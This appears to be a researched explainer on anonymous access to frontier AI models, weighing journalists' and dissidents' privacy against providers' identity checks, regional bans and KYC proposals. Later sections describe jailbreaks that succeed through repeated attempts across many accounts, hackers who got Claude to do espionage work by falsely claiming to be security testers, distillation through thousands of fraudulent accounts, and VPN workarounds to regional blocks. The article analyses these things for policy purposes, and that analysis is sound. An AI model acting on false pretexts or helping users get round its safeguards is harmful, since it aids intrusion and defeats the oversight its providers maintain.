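# Anonymous access to frontier AI models: the needs of dissidents and journalists against the control of misuse

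## Who can see what when someone uses an AI model

Frontier models are the most capable AI models available at a given time. Most people use them over the internet because they run on the maker's servers. The company that runs a model (the provider), such as OpenAI with ChatGPT or Anthropic with Claude, can therefore decide who may use it and record who asked for what. Anonymous access means using a model without anyone who handles the request being able to tell who sent it. Journalists and dissidents have reasons to want this, as do people seeking help with fraud or hacking. Providers now ask some users to prove who they are.

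A reporter in a country that jails reporters might have several hundred pages of leaked ministry documents in a language she reads badly, and want a frontier model to translate and summarise them. She is in danger if someone connects her to those pages. Her request passes through several companies on its way to the model and back, and each learns a different part of the information that links her to the documents.

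### From her laptop to the provider

The request first crosses the local network and her internet service provider (ISP), which knows who she is. Freedom of the Press Foundation, a US nonprofit that trains journalists in digital security, says ISPs collect customers' names, dates of birth, billing details and traffic volumes, and sometimes log the sites they visit. The ISP cannot read the request, because chat websites use HTTPS, which encrypts everything between the browser and the site. But the start of an HTTPS connection normally reveals the site's name, as Coastal Carolina University's *VPN Services* explains. So the ISP learns that she uses ChatGPT, when, and how heavily.

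Encryption also does not hide the size and timing of the traffic. A chatbot streams its answer a few words at a time, and the length of each encrypted packet follows the length of the text inside. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether an observer could identify a conversation's topic from size and timing alone. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, sent each one 100 times to 28 models, and mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. Then they trained classifiers on the recorded traffic. For 17 of the models, the best classifier scored above 97% on a measure where guessing gives about 50%.

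Sensitive conversations are rare in real traffic, which makes the watcher's job much harder. McDonald and Bar Or projected their results onto a network with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one on the target topic. They calculated that, for the same 17 models, a watcher could catch 5 to 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms. That projection is shaky because the test was too small to establish a false-alarm rate low enough for a whole country's traffic, and McDonald and Bar Or themselves advise a conservative reading. For three of the OpenAI models, the share of flagged conversations that are really on topic falls from 100% to 10.5% once the classifier has to catch half of the targets, and one false alarm among some 2,300 test conversations would be enough to cause that drop. But a state that already suspects this reporter has an easier task, because it need only watch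 her line and can do so for months.

OpenAI and Microsoft have since added random padding to their streamed answers. In a test on one model, padding lowered the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. Sending words in batches or mixing in fake packets helped by similar amounts on a model that proved unusually hard to protect. McDonald and Bar Or think padded traffic probably poses no practical risk under current techniques, but none of the three fixes removed the leak.

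She could use a VPN (virtual private network), which carries her traffic through an encrypted tunnel to the VPN company's servers and sends it on from there. Her ISP then sees that she is connected to the VPN, but not where her traffic goes next. The AI provider sees the VPN's IP address, the number that identifies a connection and its rough location, instead of hers. According to Freedom of the Press Foundation, an IP address in a website's records has exposed at least one journalistic investigation. But the VPN company can now collect much the same data as the ISP could before. *Choosing the VPN That's Right for You*, a guide from the US digital rights group EFF, warns that VPN advertising vastly oversells the product. TechRadar's *Does a VPN protect your privacy when using ChatGPT or Claude?* points out that the AI company still reads and stores whatever she types.

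Tor divides the trust among several operators. It is a network of more than 6,000 relays, many of them run by volunteers, and it sends her traffic through three relays run by different operators. The operator of the first relay can see her address but not her destination, while the operator of the last, called the exit relay, can see the destination but not her address. *Limitations of the Tor network*, from Tails, an operating system that sends all its traffic through Tor, describes what others can still see. Her ISP can see that she is using Tor unless she enters through a bridge, an entry point meant to hide that fact. The provider can also see that she is using Tor, because the list of exit relays is public, and many websites block Tor or make its users solve puzzles. Someone who watches both ends of the route at once may be able to match the traffic going in with the traffic coming out,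 and no network fast enough for web browsing can fully prevent that.

Someone using Tor still needs HTTPS, because without it the exit relay could read her documents as they pass through. Tor Project's *HTTPS* treats the two as separate protections, with Tor hiding her location and HTTPS hiding what she sends.

### What the provider and its contractors hold

The encryption ends at the provider, because the model can only translate the documents if they are unencrypted. Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), the company collects prompts and uploaded files, and monitors content for misuse. It also collects the account holder's name, contact details, date of birth and payment information, the IP address and time of each request, and the device's name, operating system and identifiers. The reporter lives outside the United States, but OpenAI's policy for the rest of the world has the same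 clause on IP addresses and request times, as quoted in the *Provision record* from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms.

What she types or uploads can identify her even if her account does not. A file may carry its author's name in hidden fields, a ministry may know which six officials received a memo, and her prompts may have a recognizable style. *HRF’s AI for Individual Rights Newsletter #2* (2025), from the Human Rights Foundation, a US group that supports dissidents, advises them to assume that anyone running a public chatbot can collect what they type and perhaps link it to them. It tells them to avoid unusual phrases and personal anecdotes, and to keep a separate persona for each topic.

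If she pays, a payment processor and her bank learn her name and that she buys AI services. If the provider asks for identification, another company may also collect her data. Since July 2026, Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* has said that the company may ask consumer users to confirm their age or identity. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, a contractor, Persona Identities, collects and holds the photograph of the identity document and the selfie. Anthropic keeps no copies of the images but can view them on Persona's platform, for instance when a user appeals. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reports that the data can also include a facial geometry template, a set of measurements taken from the face.

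The payment processor and the identity contractor have her name but not the documents. The provider has the documents and the account record that links them to her name.

An API lets software, rather than a person at a chat page, send requests to a model. If a journalist uses a translation tool that her newspaper built on an API, the provider sees the newspaper's account and server rather than hers. Her name is then in the newspaper's logs, which may be safer or may be the first place the police look. Business customers' contracts with OpenAI, rather than its privacy policy, cover the content they send through its API.

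### Anonymity, pseudonymity, confidentiality, unlinkability

People use "private" and "anonymous" loosely, but a tool can supply one kind of protection and none of another. *Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols* (Cooper, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2013), a guide for engineers, defines anonymity relative to an observer. A person is anonymous when that observer cannot pick her out from a set of people who look the same to it, called the anonymity set. She can therefore be anonymous to the provider but fully known to her ISP. Anonymity is also weaker when the set is small. Tor makes its users look alike, but this does little to protect the only Tor user in a small town.

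Full anonymity means that nobody handling a request can tell who sent it. Under pseudonymity, a less demanding standard, a user's requests carry a lasting account or label that does not lead to her legal name. Confidentiality means that others cannot read what she sends, whether or not they know she sent it. Unlinkability means that an observer cannot recognise two requests as coming from the same person. Lantern, which makes a tool for getting around censorship, summarises a 2010 paper on terminology that defines unlinkability numerically. With *n* possible senders, two messages are unlinkable if the observer's estimate of the chance that they share an author stays close to 1/*n*.

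| | Anonymity | Pseudonymity | Confidentiality | Unlinkability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPN | Hides her address from the provider; the VPN company can know her | No effect on the account | Against the ISP, not the provider | None once she logs in |
| Prepaid account without a name | Not alone: her IP address still shows | Yes | None | None: every request shares the account |
| Tor | Strong for her location; lost if the account or content names her | Supports it | Hides the destination from the ISP; content needs HTTPS | Good between separate sessions without a login |
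| HTTPS encryption | None | None | In transit, not at the provider | None |

A reporter who reaches ChatGPT through Tor but signs in to an account in her own name hides only her location from OpenAI. The Human Rights Foundation therefore tells dissidents to use a VPN and, where a service allows it, not to sign in. Even then, the provider may recognise a user's browser by its particular mix of settings, a technique called fingerprinting.

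The Human Rights Foundation describes Routstr, a marketplace where people use AI models under a pseudonym and prepay with e-cash, a form of digital money built on Bitcoin that hides the payer. But anyone can become a supplier on Routstr, so a journalist using it would be showing leaked documents to a stranger. Everything she does under one pseudonym is also linked, so a single slip, such as one request from her home connection or one mention of her editor, attaches her name to all of it, including what she sent months earlier.

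### Who might come after her

VPNs and Tor most directly address network surveillance by a user's own government. That government can demand the ISP's logs, and it can see that she uses one of these tools, which may be enough to draw attention to her.

Neither protection helps if the police seize her laptop and open it while she is signed in, because they can then read her past conversations without asking the provider. ChatGPT keeps chats in the account until the user deletes them, and OpenAI then removes them from its systems after 30 days, according to Tom's Guide's *20 million ChatGPT logs are to be shown in court*.

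A government can also send the provider a legal demand. Under OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026), US authorities need a subpoena or equivalent to obtain non-content data, such as a name, email address or payment record, and a warrant or equivalent to obtain prompts and files. OpenAI's US company may comply directly with a foreign government's demand if the demand would bind a company in that country and if disclosure fits US law and international human rights norms. Otherwise the foreign government must go through treaties or similar channels. OpenAI notifies the user before disclosure unless the law forbids it or the case is exceptional, such as an emergency. The human rights condition is the reporter's main defence, but it depends on someone at OpenAI recognising that the case is about journalism, and a ministry that wants her name would probably describe it as something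 else, such as theft of state documents.

Government demands for user data are still few, but growing. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 224 requests for non-content data and disclosed data in 146 cases. It received 75 requests for content and disclosed data in 62. For the first half of 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 620 and 146 requests, respectively. These totals do not separate requests about journalists from those about fraudsters. OpenAI also accepts civil subpoenas, so a minister's business partner could seek a user's data through a lawsuit. In the case that *The New York Times* brought against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to keep consumer ChatGPT content indefinitely. The obligation lasted until September 2025, and users who deleted chats while it applied could not count on their removal within 30 days.

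An employee or contractor whom a government has bribed or threatened could look up a reporter's account without a court order, and she would get no notice. A thief who breaks into the provider, the payment processor or the identity contractor takes whatever that company has stored. Tor helps against these two only to the extent that it kept her IP address out of the records.

### What a provider uses identity for

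Anthropic says it checks identity to prevent abuse, enforce its usage policies and meet legal obligations. In practice, this involves four tasks that require different information.

Providers may identify users in order to refuse access, for example to a child or to someone in a country they do not serve. They need only a fact such as age or country for this, but an identity document also reveals the user's name. Providers also want to link accounts. If someone splits a harmful project across ten accounts so that each looks innocent, the provider can detect it only by noticing a repeated card, device or face. Bans also require some way to recognize a user, and they last only if they attach to something the banned person cannot easily replace, such as a passport rather than an email address. OpenAI may keep data from banned accounts for purposes like these even after the user asks for deletion.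 Tracing an offender after the harm does require a legal identity, held by the provider or by someone the police can ask.

The same records also help the reporter's enemies. If she pays for two accounts with one card, the card number links the two personas she kept separate on the Human Rights Foundation's advice, just as it links a fraudster's ten accounts.

Much of the argument over these checks uses a banking term, know your customer (KYC), which is the duty, first imposed on banks, to establish and record who a customer is and to watch for suspicious conduct. A bank takes a name, address and date of birth, checks them against a document, and works out what the customer's normal business looks like. It then monitors the account for payments that do not fit, reports the suspicious ones to the authorities and keeps the file for years. Someone who proposes KYC for AI may therefore mean only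 the identity check, or the monitoring and reporting as well. Card payments already extend some of KYC to AI providers. The bank that issued the reporter's card checked her identity when she opened the account, so anyone who obtains the payment record from the provider and has power over the bank can get her name without seeing her passport.

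## What the main providers require of users today

Anthropic requires new users to enter a code sent by text message before they can chat. OpenAI has dropped this requirement for ChatGPT but kept it for developers. Both companies may also ask for a passport or similar document, and they refuse to serve people in some countries.

### Opening an account

Anthropic's *Verify your phone number* requires every new user to provide a mobile number from a country where the company offers Claude. Anthropic does not accept landlines, Google Voice or other internet-based numbers, or numbers created in apps. One number can verify up to three accounts, and users cannot change an account's number later.

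Anthropic says it uses the phone number only for verification. But many countries require identification to buy a SIM card, so a mobile number can often be traced to a legal name. The numbers Anthropic refuses are the easiest to get without identification. A shared number also links two accounts, as a shared payment card does.

ChatGPT users do not need a phone number, according to OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?*. Developers need one to create their first API key (the password that lets their software send requests to a model) but not later ones. In some countries OpenAI can send the verification code through WhatsApp. In April 2024 the company opened a basic version of ChatGPT to people without an account. They still gave OpenAI their IP address and browser details, but no name, email address or phone number.

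Google sometimes requires phone verification to create or sign in to an account, according to a 2024 version of its help page. Google accepts home phone numbers if the user chooses a voice call. Because the check is not always required, a person cannot know beforehand whether she will need a number. xAI, Meta and Mistral run their own chatbots but have also released some of their models as open-weight files, which people can download and run. Someone who runs one on her own computer needs no account with the maker and does not send her questions to anyone.

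Paid plans also require a payment card. In 2025 Anthropic told customers with declined cards to check that the billing address matched the card's country of origin and that Anthropic accepted payments from that country. A reporter whose only bank is in an unsupported country would fail that check even if she had found a phone number elsewhere. But the payment rules do not always match the access rules. *Claude封号简史* (袁, 2026), a history of Claude bans on the Chinese site Huxiu, described a payment page that offered UnionPay, China's main card network, and let customers choose China as their billing region. Claude had also gained a Chinese-language interface. Anthropic still does not permit the use of Claude from mainland China.

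A work email address can also tie an account to an employer. Anthropic's privacy policy, archived by ConductAtlas, warns that the company may link an account opened with a work address to the employer's business account. A journalist who wants to keep a project from her newsroom's administrators should therefore sign up with a different address.

### Countries and company owners

OpenAI publishes a list of the countries and territories where it supports its API, and may block or suspend accounts used anywhere else. The list includes some countries that jail journalists, such as Afghanistan and Azerbaijan.

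Anthropic restricts access by the user's physical location. *Best VPN for Claude in 2026* (Nikolic, 2026), a buying guide on the technology site Gizmodo, lists mainland China, Hong Kong, Macau, Iran and North Korea among the unsupported places. Russia is also unsupported. The rule applies to visitors too, so an American correspondent in Beijing may not use her paid account until she leaves.

According to OpenAI's *I'm traveling to a different country and I can't access ChatGPT*, someone who has been online in an unsupported region may still see a location error after returning home. OpenAI advises clearing the browser's cache and cookies or trying another browser, which suggests that the error can come from data stored in the browser as well as from the current IP address.

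In September 2025 Anthropic announced in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* that it would no longer serve organizations controlled from places such as China, wherever those organizations operate. The rule covers any organization more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions. One of Anthropic's worries was distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers. In February 2026, as 袁 recounts, Anthropic accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek and others of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

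Nikolic reads the ownership rule as also excluding individuals who work for a company with its headquarters or majority owner in an unsupported region, even if they live in a supported country. On that reading, a Russian who has emigrated but still works remotely for a Moscow firm is ineligible.

This rule has been in place since 2025, according to *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) by Meduza, a Russian newsroom in exile. Anthropic's own announcement of September 2025 confirms this. In November 2026, Russian news outlets reported the rule as a new ban that would start on November 12, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* likewise described an "updated policy" with that date. The confusion probably arose because a new version of Anthropic's general usage policy took effect that day. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update*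 (2026) describes most of the changes in that version as clarifications of existing rules. The rules on regions are in a separate document.

### VPNs and Tor

Anthropic's rules do not mention VPNs, as Nikolic points out. A VPN changes the IP address that Anthropic sees, but eligibility depends on where the user physically is. Someone in Paris may therefore use a VPN to keep her traffic private on hotel Wi-Fi, while someone in Tehran breaks the rules with or without one. People in Iran and China often need a VPN to get past their own government's blocks, so a dissident there has to evade both the state and the provider.

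Nikolic tried Claude on five commercial VPNs. Claude worked normally on all five through a server in Nikolic's own country. Through a German server, three worked without any check and two brought up a one-click test from Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites. Nikolic's guide carries sales links for all five VPNs, and only one person ran the trial, from a place where Claude is available. Still, the trial shows that Anthropic was not blocking VPN addresses wholesale in November 2026.

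Enforcement changed in the autumn. On October 3, *Anthropic массово блокирует аккаунты Claude за VPN* (Jin, 2026) reported on the Russian technology site iXBT that Anthropic was closing VPN users' accounts in large numbers without having announced a policy change. *Anthropic усилила блокировки Claude* (Черкесова) described users in Russia and Hong Kong losing access, and suggested that Anthropic was applying its old regional limits more strictly. That explanation fits the published rules better than a new ban on VPNs would. Some of those who lost access had paid for Claude for months.

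A VPN's German IP address does not reveal that the customer is in Moscow, so Anthropic presumably relies on other signs too. Users do not know which ones. 袁 writes that Chinese users trade theories about IP addresses, time zones and language settings, and call the subject a kind of mysticism. One of them had used Claude for more than a year, at first only in English for fear of being noticed, when Anthropic closed his account because its system classified him as under 18. Others buy accounts from resellers or use relay services that pass requests on to Claude. This is a poor option for a dissident, because the reseller or relay may be able to read what she types.

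OpenAI treats VPNs as a technical problem. In *Network recommendations for ChatGPT errors on web and apps*, it tells iPhone users who see a warning about unusual activity to sign in again, reinstall the app and then disable their VPN. Most people lose little by this, but a reporter who follows the advice lets her ISP see that she is connecting to ChatGPT and lets OpenAI see her real IP address. The same page lists the web domains that ChatGPT needs, including the one Cloudflare uses to test suspicious visitors.

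That page has no rule on Tor, and neither do Anthropic's pages on phone and identity checks. Any rule about location is a particular problem for Tor users because their traffic may leave the network through a relay in another country, and the relay changes from time to time. A Tor user in Paris can comply with Anthropic's policy and still appear to sign in from three countries in one afternoon, perhaps including an unsupported one. She would then have to prove her location, which she used Tor to hide.

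In *[Bug] "Not currently available in your location" error*, a complaint on Google's developer forum, a paying subscriber reports that Google's coding tool Antigravity rejected his account as ineligible because of its location. He was sending all his traffic through a proxy, a server that relays it much as a VPN does. He thought the rejection was a bug, and one complaint is not enough to establish whether the proxy caused it.

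### When a provider asks for a passport

OpenAI was the first of the two companies to ask for identity documents. In April 2025 it published a plan to require developers to obtain "Verified Organization" status before using some of its future models. Singh reported in the Indian newspaper Business Standard that a developer had to show a government ID from a country that OpenAI's API supports. Each ID could verify only one organization every 90 days, and OpenAI warned that some organizations would not qualify. OpenAI said it wanted to reduce unsafe use of its models.

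OpenAI's current rules, in *API Organization Verification*, apply more widely and are stricter about repeat verification. OpenAI may now ask for verification before someone can use certain products, features, models or programs. Each person can verify only one account or organization, and OpenAI may block someone who tries to verify more. Anthropic began its own checks in April 2026, according to EconoTimes.

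| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| When it may ask | For certain capabilities, in routine integrity checks, or for safety and compliance | For certain products, features, models or programs |
| Documents it accepts | Physical passport, driver's license or national ID from most countries | Physical government ID from a supported country, including residence permits |
| Documents it refuses | Digital and mobile IDs, scans, photocopies, temporary paper IDs | Digital and mobile IDs, scans, photocopies, temporary paper IDs |
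| Selfie | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| What organizations provide | Legal name, address and registration number, plus one person's ID | Legal name, address and official documents; sometimes a tax or registration number, or one person's ID |
| Who holds the images | Persona, a contractor; Anthropic can view them | Not stated in the verification rules |
| If the check fails | Several attempts, then a form to contact support | Existing access continues; staff cannot override the result |

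A participant in the thread *Organization Verification Policy* on OpenAI's developer forum says that OpenAI also uses Persona as its contractor. If that is still true, one company handles identity documents for both providers.

The thread began with someone asking whether a Russian passport rules a person out wherever they live. OpenAI's rule, as worded, depends on the country that issued the document. An exile in Berlin whose only document is a passport from an unsupported country would fail the ID check, although Germany is supported. A German residence permit might solve the problem, since OpenAI accepts residence permits, but people who have just fled are the least likely to have one.

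Both companies require a physical document and refuse digital IDs, without giving a reason in their instructions. A photographed card is probably easier to check consistently across many countries. But some digital IDs can prove a single fact, such as that the holder is over 18, without revealing anything else, which a photographed passport cannot do.

### How many users the checks affect

Anthropic has given two accounts of which users it checks. When its new privacy policy drew attention in June 2026, spokesperson Michael Aciman said that the ID clause affected only a small subset of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned. He said the check gave them a way to appeal instead of losing their accounts outright, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. Anthropic's help page says that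 users may also be asked for ID when they try to use certain capabilities or as part of "routine platform integrity checks", neither of which depends on a flag. The privacy policy refers only to "certain circumstances", which it does not explain, as Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* noted.

Both descriptions can be true, because Aciman was talking about practice in June, while the written rules already allow Anthropic to check many more people. By November 12 the company had published no figures on how many users it had checked, so outsiders cannot tell whether the practice has grown. The privacy policy clause applies to Claude's Free, Pro and Max plans. Business customers and developers come under other contracts, though Anthropic has started to verify organizations too.

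In October 2026 users began to complain that Anthropic had banned them immediately after they uploaded a Russian passport. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes a Russian citizen who lives in New Zealand on a four-year visa. New Zealand is a supported country, and Anthropic had charged him for his subscription two days before it closed his account. Russians in Georgia and Armenia told similar stories. One published a letter in which Anthropic said that automated systems had found many signs of policy violations and that staff had confirmed them. The letter did not specify the violations.

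Anthropic's regional policy has no rule about nationality, and the company had not commented on the complaints when Meduza published. Anthropic may be treating a Russian passport as evidence that the user is really in Russia. Or it may have flagged these accounts earlier, for instance over VPN use, and asked for a passport only for that reason. In that case the passport would not have caused the ban that followed its upload.

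Reports from Chinese citizens suggest that there is no simple ban by nationality. Some told EconoTimes that they had passed the check with a Chinese passport and kept their access. Another passed on October 31 but lost his account on November 12 after a second review. The passport may be one of several factors, though complaints on social media are a poor guide to how often each outcome occurs, since people who pass have little reason to post. An exile who loses her account cannot find out whether her passport counted against her. If Russian passports did count against users, this would hurt newsrooms like Meduza, whose journalists use an AI model to translate their reporting into English.

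Banned users can appeal, but they must log in to the banned account to reach the form, according to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeal*. Anthropic closed 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, 袁 reports. It received 398,000 appeals and reversed about 42,000 bans, or 11% of those appealed. Most of the closed accounts probably belonged to spammers and fraudsters who never expected to get them back, so the 11% does not measure how often Anthropic bans the wrong person.

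Enforcement is also slow enough that providers can earn substantial revenue from rule-breakers before detecting them. Anthropic disclosed in its stock market listing documents that 5 to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to have broken its policies or commercial terms. 袁 estimates this revenue at roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion and thinks Chinese users account for a considerable part of it, but gives no breakdown by country.

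### What Anthropic may give to the authorities

On its help page about identity checks, Anthropic promises to keep the data between the user, itself and its fraud-prevention contractors, "except where legally required to respond to valid legal processes". Its privacy policy allows broader disclosure. Under the version that took effect on July 8, 2026, archived by ConductAtlas, Anthropic may share personal data with authorities or other third parties when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to comply with the law or an enforceable government request. It may do so on the same basis to prevent serious harm to people or property, to address fraud "or other illegal activity", or to enforce its terms and protect the rights and safety of itself, its users or others.

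Only the first of those purposes involves a legal demand, so for the others Anthropic needs no court order or government request. The policy counts ID images, ID numbers and facial templates as personal data, so on its face the wider permission covers them, despite the narrower promise on the help page. The clause also does not specify which country's law determines whether an activity is illegal, and in some countries publishing a leaked memo is a crime. Anthropic's staff might well refuse to help prosecute a journalist for that, but the policy leaves the decision to them.

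This permission is older than the ID checks. The January 2026 version already let Anthropic give data to regulators "in response to their requests for such information or to assist in investigations". It also allowed disclosures to protect someone's safety or to prevent fraud. The July text is tighter in one respect, because it refers to an "enforceable" request. More importantly, Anthropic now also collects passports and face measurements, which fall under a permission it wrote when it held mostly email addresses, payment details and chats. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) lists a further policy revision on September 12 that added eleven sentences.

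### The order to exclude foreigners

Anthropic published the July policy on June 8, 2026. That same week it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, then its most capable models. On Friday, June 12, the US Commerce Department used its export-control powers to order the company to block foreign nationals' access to both. In response, Anthropic withdrew the two models from everyone, including Americans, and restored them on July 1. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, describes the episode as part of a licensing system in practice. An executive order from the same month had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

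Export controls usually depend on where something is sent. But US rules can also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, so citizenship can matter too. Anthropic probably could not have sorted its users by citizenship. It had their phone numbers, IP addresses and, for paying customers, card details, none of which shows citizenship. A German student in Boston, for example, may have an American phone number and bank card. A passport would show it, but Anthropic had asked few users for one.

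The timing is evidence against Techzine's suggestion at the time that Anthropic might want identity checks in order to bring the two models back. Anthropic had started checking IDs in April, published the new policy four days before the order, and restored the models a week before the policy took effect.

Still, the order gave providers a commercial reason to record nationality. If Anthropic had known every user's citizenship in June, it could have cut off only foreigners and kept serving Americans, at far less cost. An order that costs a company less is also easier for a government to issue. The reporter is a foreigner under American law, so showing her passport would shut her out under another order like this one.

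## The case for verifying who uses the most capable models

The reporter takes on some risk whenever a provider records her name. People who want providers to record it anyway argue that some users could do serious damage with a frontier model, and that a company cannot reliably stop them without knowing who they are. The argument has five steps:

1. The most capable models can help someone do grave harm.
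2. No provider can make a model refuse every harmful request, or filter out every one that slips through.
3. Some harmful projects consist of requests that each look innocent, so the provider has to know which requests belong together.
4. Banning a user achieves little if that user can open another account for nothing.
5. People who know that the provider can name them are less likely to try.

Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out much of this case in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). They want to make it "difficult or unappealing" for bad actors to reach a model's dangerous capabilities, and they propose that AI companies vet some users much as banks vet customers.

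### Borrowing from banks

Under one proposal, a company first decides which uses of a risky capability it will allow. An applicant submits a statement of intended use, as biologists at many universities must before they start research that could also be used to make weapons. The company then checks a government ID, searches terrorist watch lists and news coverage for the applicant's name, and reviews the applicant's past requests to its models. After granting access, it keeps checking that the user's requests fit the stated purpose.

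Shah and colleagues also take their warning signs from banking: a sudden jump in activity, a change in who owns the account, or a connection from a high-risk country. A VPN would hide the country, so they write that "prohibiting the use of VPNs may be necessary". Such a ban would prevent the reporter from hiding her use of the model from her ISP, but they have in mind people who want dual-use capabilities, which can serve both research and attacks. Translating a memo is not such a capability. They accept that KYC raises privacy concerns and creates obstacles for legitimate users.

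US banks must report transactions above $10,000 in a day. Some customers avoided this by splitting large sums into smaller ones, which lawmakers then made a crime. An AI user can likewise split a harmful project into smaller requests, but no figure like $10,000 marks the point where ordinary questions about software flaws become preparation for a break-in, so an AI company has to rely far more on judgement than a bank does. Companies that make DNA to order are a closer comparison. US guidance recommends that they screen each order for known pathogens and also verify that the customer is "a legitimate member of the scientific community", since a vaccine laboratory and a terrorist could order the same sequence.

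An older proposal would verify the companies that build models rather than the people who use them. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) urged the US government to require cloud companies, which rent out computing power, to verify any customer who rents enough to train a frontier model and to report high-risk customers to the government. They pointed out that a cloud company can cut off rented computing at any time, whereas nobody can recall a chip after exporting it. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can likewise cut off access to it at any time.

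Egan and Heim saw no need to trade away privacy, because cloud companies already measure each customer's computing to bill for it. That was plausible for their scheme, which was aimed at the few developers who train frontier models and excluded the everyday running of finished models. But showing a passport may harm a dissident far more than showing registration papers harms a company.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made cloud companies verify the identities of their foreign customers. A year later President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind it. Companies instead introduced identity checks for ordinary AI users through their own policies.

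### What someone could do with a frontier model

When Shah and colleagues wrote, early evidence suggested that existing models did not meaningfully help anyone cause severe harm. They were planning for later models that could, and such models now exist for hacking.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated company networks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to break all the way through a small, weakly defended one. AISI then built harder networks. The hardest has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both compromised it without human help in every run they completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2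 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, and that the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The simulation also had no security team watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. So the result is some evidence of what a person could do after getting past the safeguards, but it does not show what a member of the public could do to a well-guarded company. The $50 cost is too low to deter anyone. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded by telling organizations to reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

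Biological weapons are a worry as well as hacking. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had also blocked research that could have led to such weapons, WDBO reported.

### Refusals run out against someone who can keep trying

Providers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users look for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer anyway. Shah and colleagues doubt that anyone can make a model completely resistant to them. They point to image recognition, where researchers have written more than 9,000 papers on a similar weakness over a decade, yet an attacker with full access to a system can still fool it easily.

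Refusals have nevertheless improved. OpenAI reports that, on its own cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refuses 91.5% of disallowed requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve still gets an answer. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, a user whose account OpenAI closed after three attempts would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.915³, or about 23%. A user who could open ten such accounts would have thirty attempts, raising the probability to 1 − 0.915³⁰, or about 93%.

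Real attempts are not independent, because a skilled attacker learns from each refusal and a clumsy one may repeat the same failure thirty times. An answer that gets through may also be useless. Still, the calculation shows why people who work on safeguards care so much about accounts, since a refusal rate that looks high for one request protects poorly against someone who can keep trying indefinitely.

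OpenAI already varies its safeguards by account. It trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk, and it also monitors more of these users' past activity. This requires an account with a history but not a legal name, although a flagged user who can open a new account under another pseudonym is no longer flagged.

### Harm that shows only across many requests

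In September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using Claude to spy on organizations in several countries, and it attributed the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group went after roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude also made things up, such as login details that did not work, so the hackers had to check its results.

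Each task the hackers gave Claude looked legitimate on its own. They also claimed to work for security companies that were testing defences, and Claude acted on that claim. Anthropic caught the campaign because the activity went on for so long, then spent ten days working out its extent and banning accounts as it found them. If Anthropic had verified the organization behind each account, it could have checked that claim at the start. A state can still set up a real security company, but that takes more effort than typing a false claim into a prompt.

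Chinese AI developers' copying of Claude's answers was even harder to detect from any single request. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts therefore averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily reach. One typical prompt was an instruction to Claude to act as an expert data analyst. The copying became apparent only when tens of thousands of similar prompts arrived from coordinated accounts.

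Anthropic connected accounts by their shared payment methods and synchronized timing, and traced some of them to particular researchers. Unlinkable accounts would have prevented this, because they would have hidden the links within the copying campaign just as they hide the links between the reporter's separate personas.

None of the three developers had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusations. According to Just Security, OpenAI made a similar complaint to a congressional committee, saying that DeepSeek employees had found ways round its access restrictions to collect answers. Anthropic argues that copying is dangerous because the copied model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. But Anthropic also competes with these companies, so it would want to stop them from copying its product even if the copies were safe.

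### A ban is only as strong as the next sign-up is hard

The developers bought access from resellers, which run large numbers of fraudulent accounts. One reseller managed more than 20,000 at once and mixed the copying with other customers' ordinary requests. "When one account is banned, a new one takes its place", Anthropic wrote. The company responded by tightening verification for education, security research and startup accounts, the types that fraudsters had exploited most.

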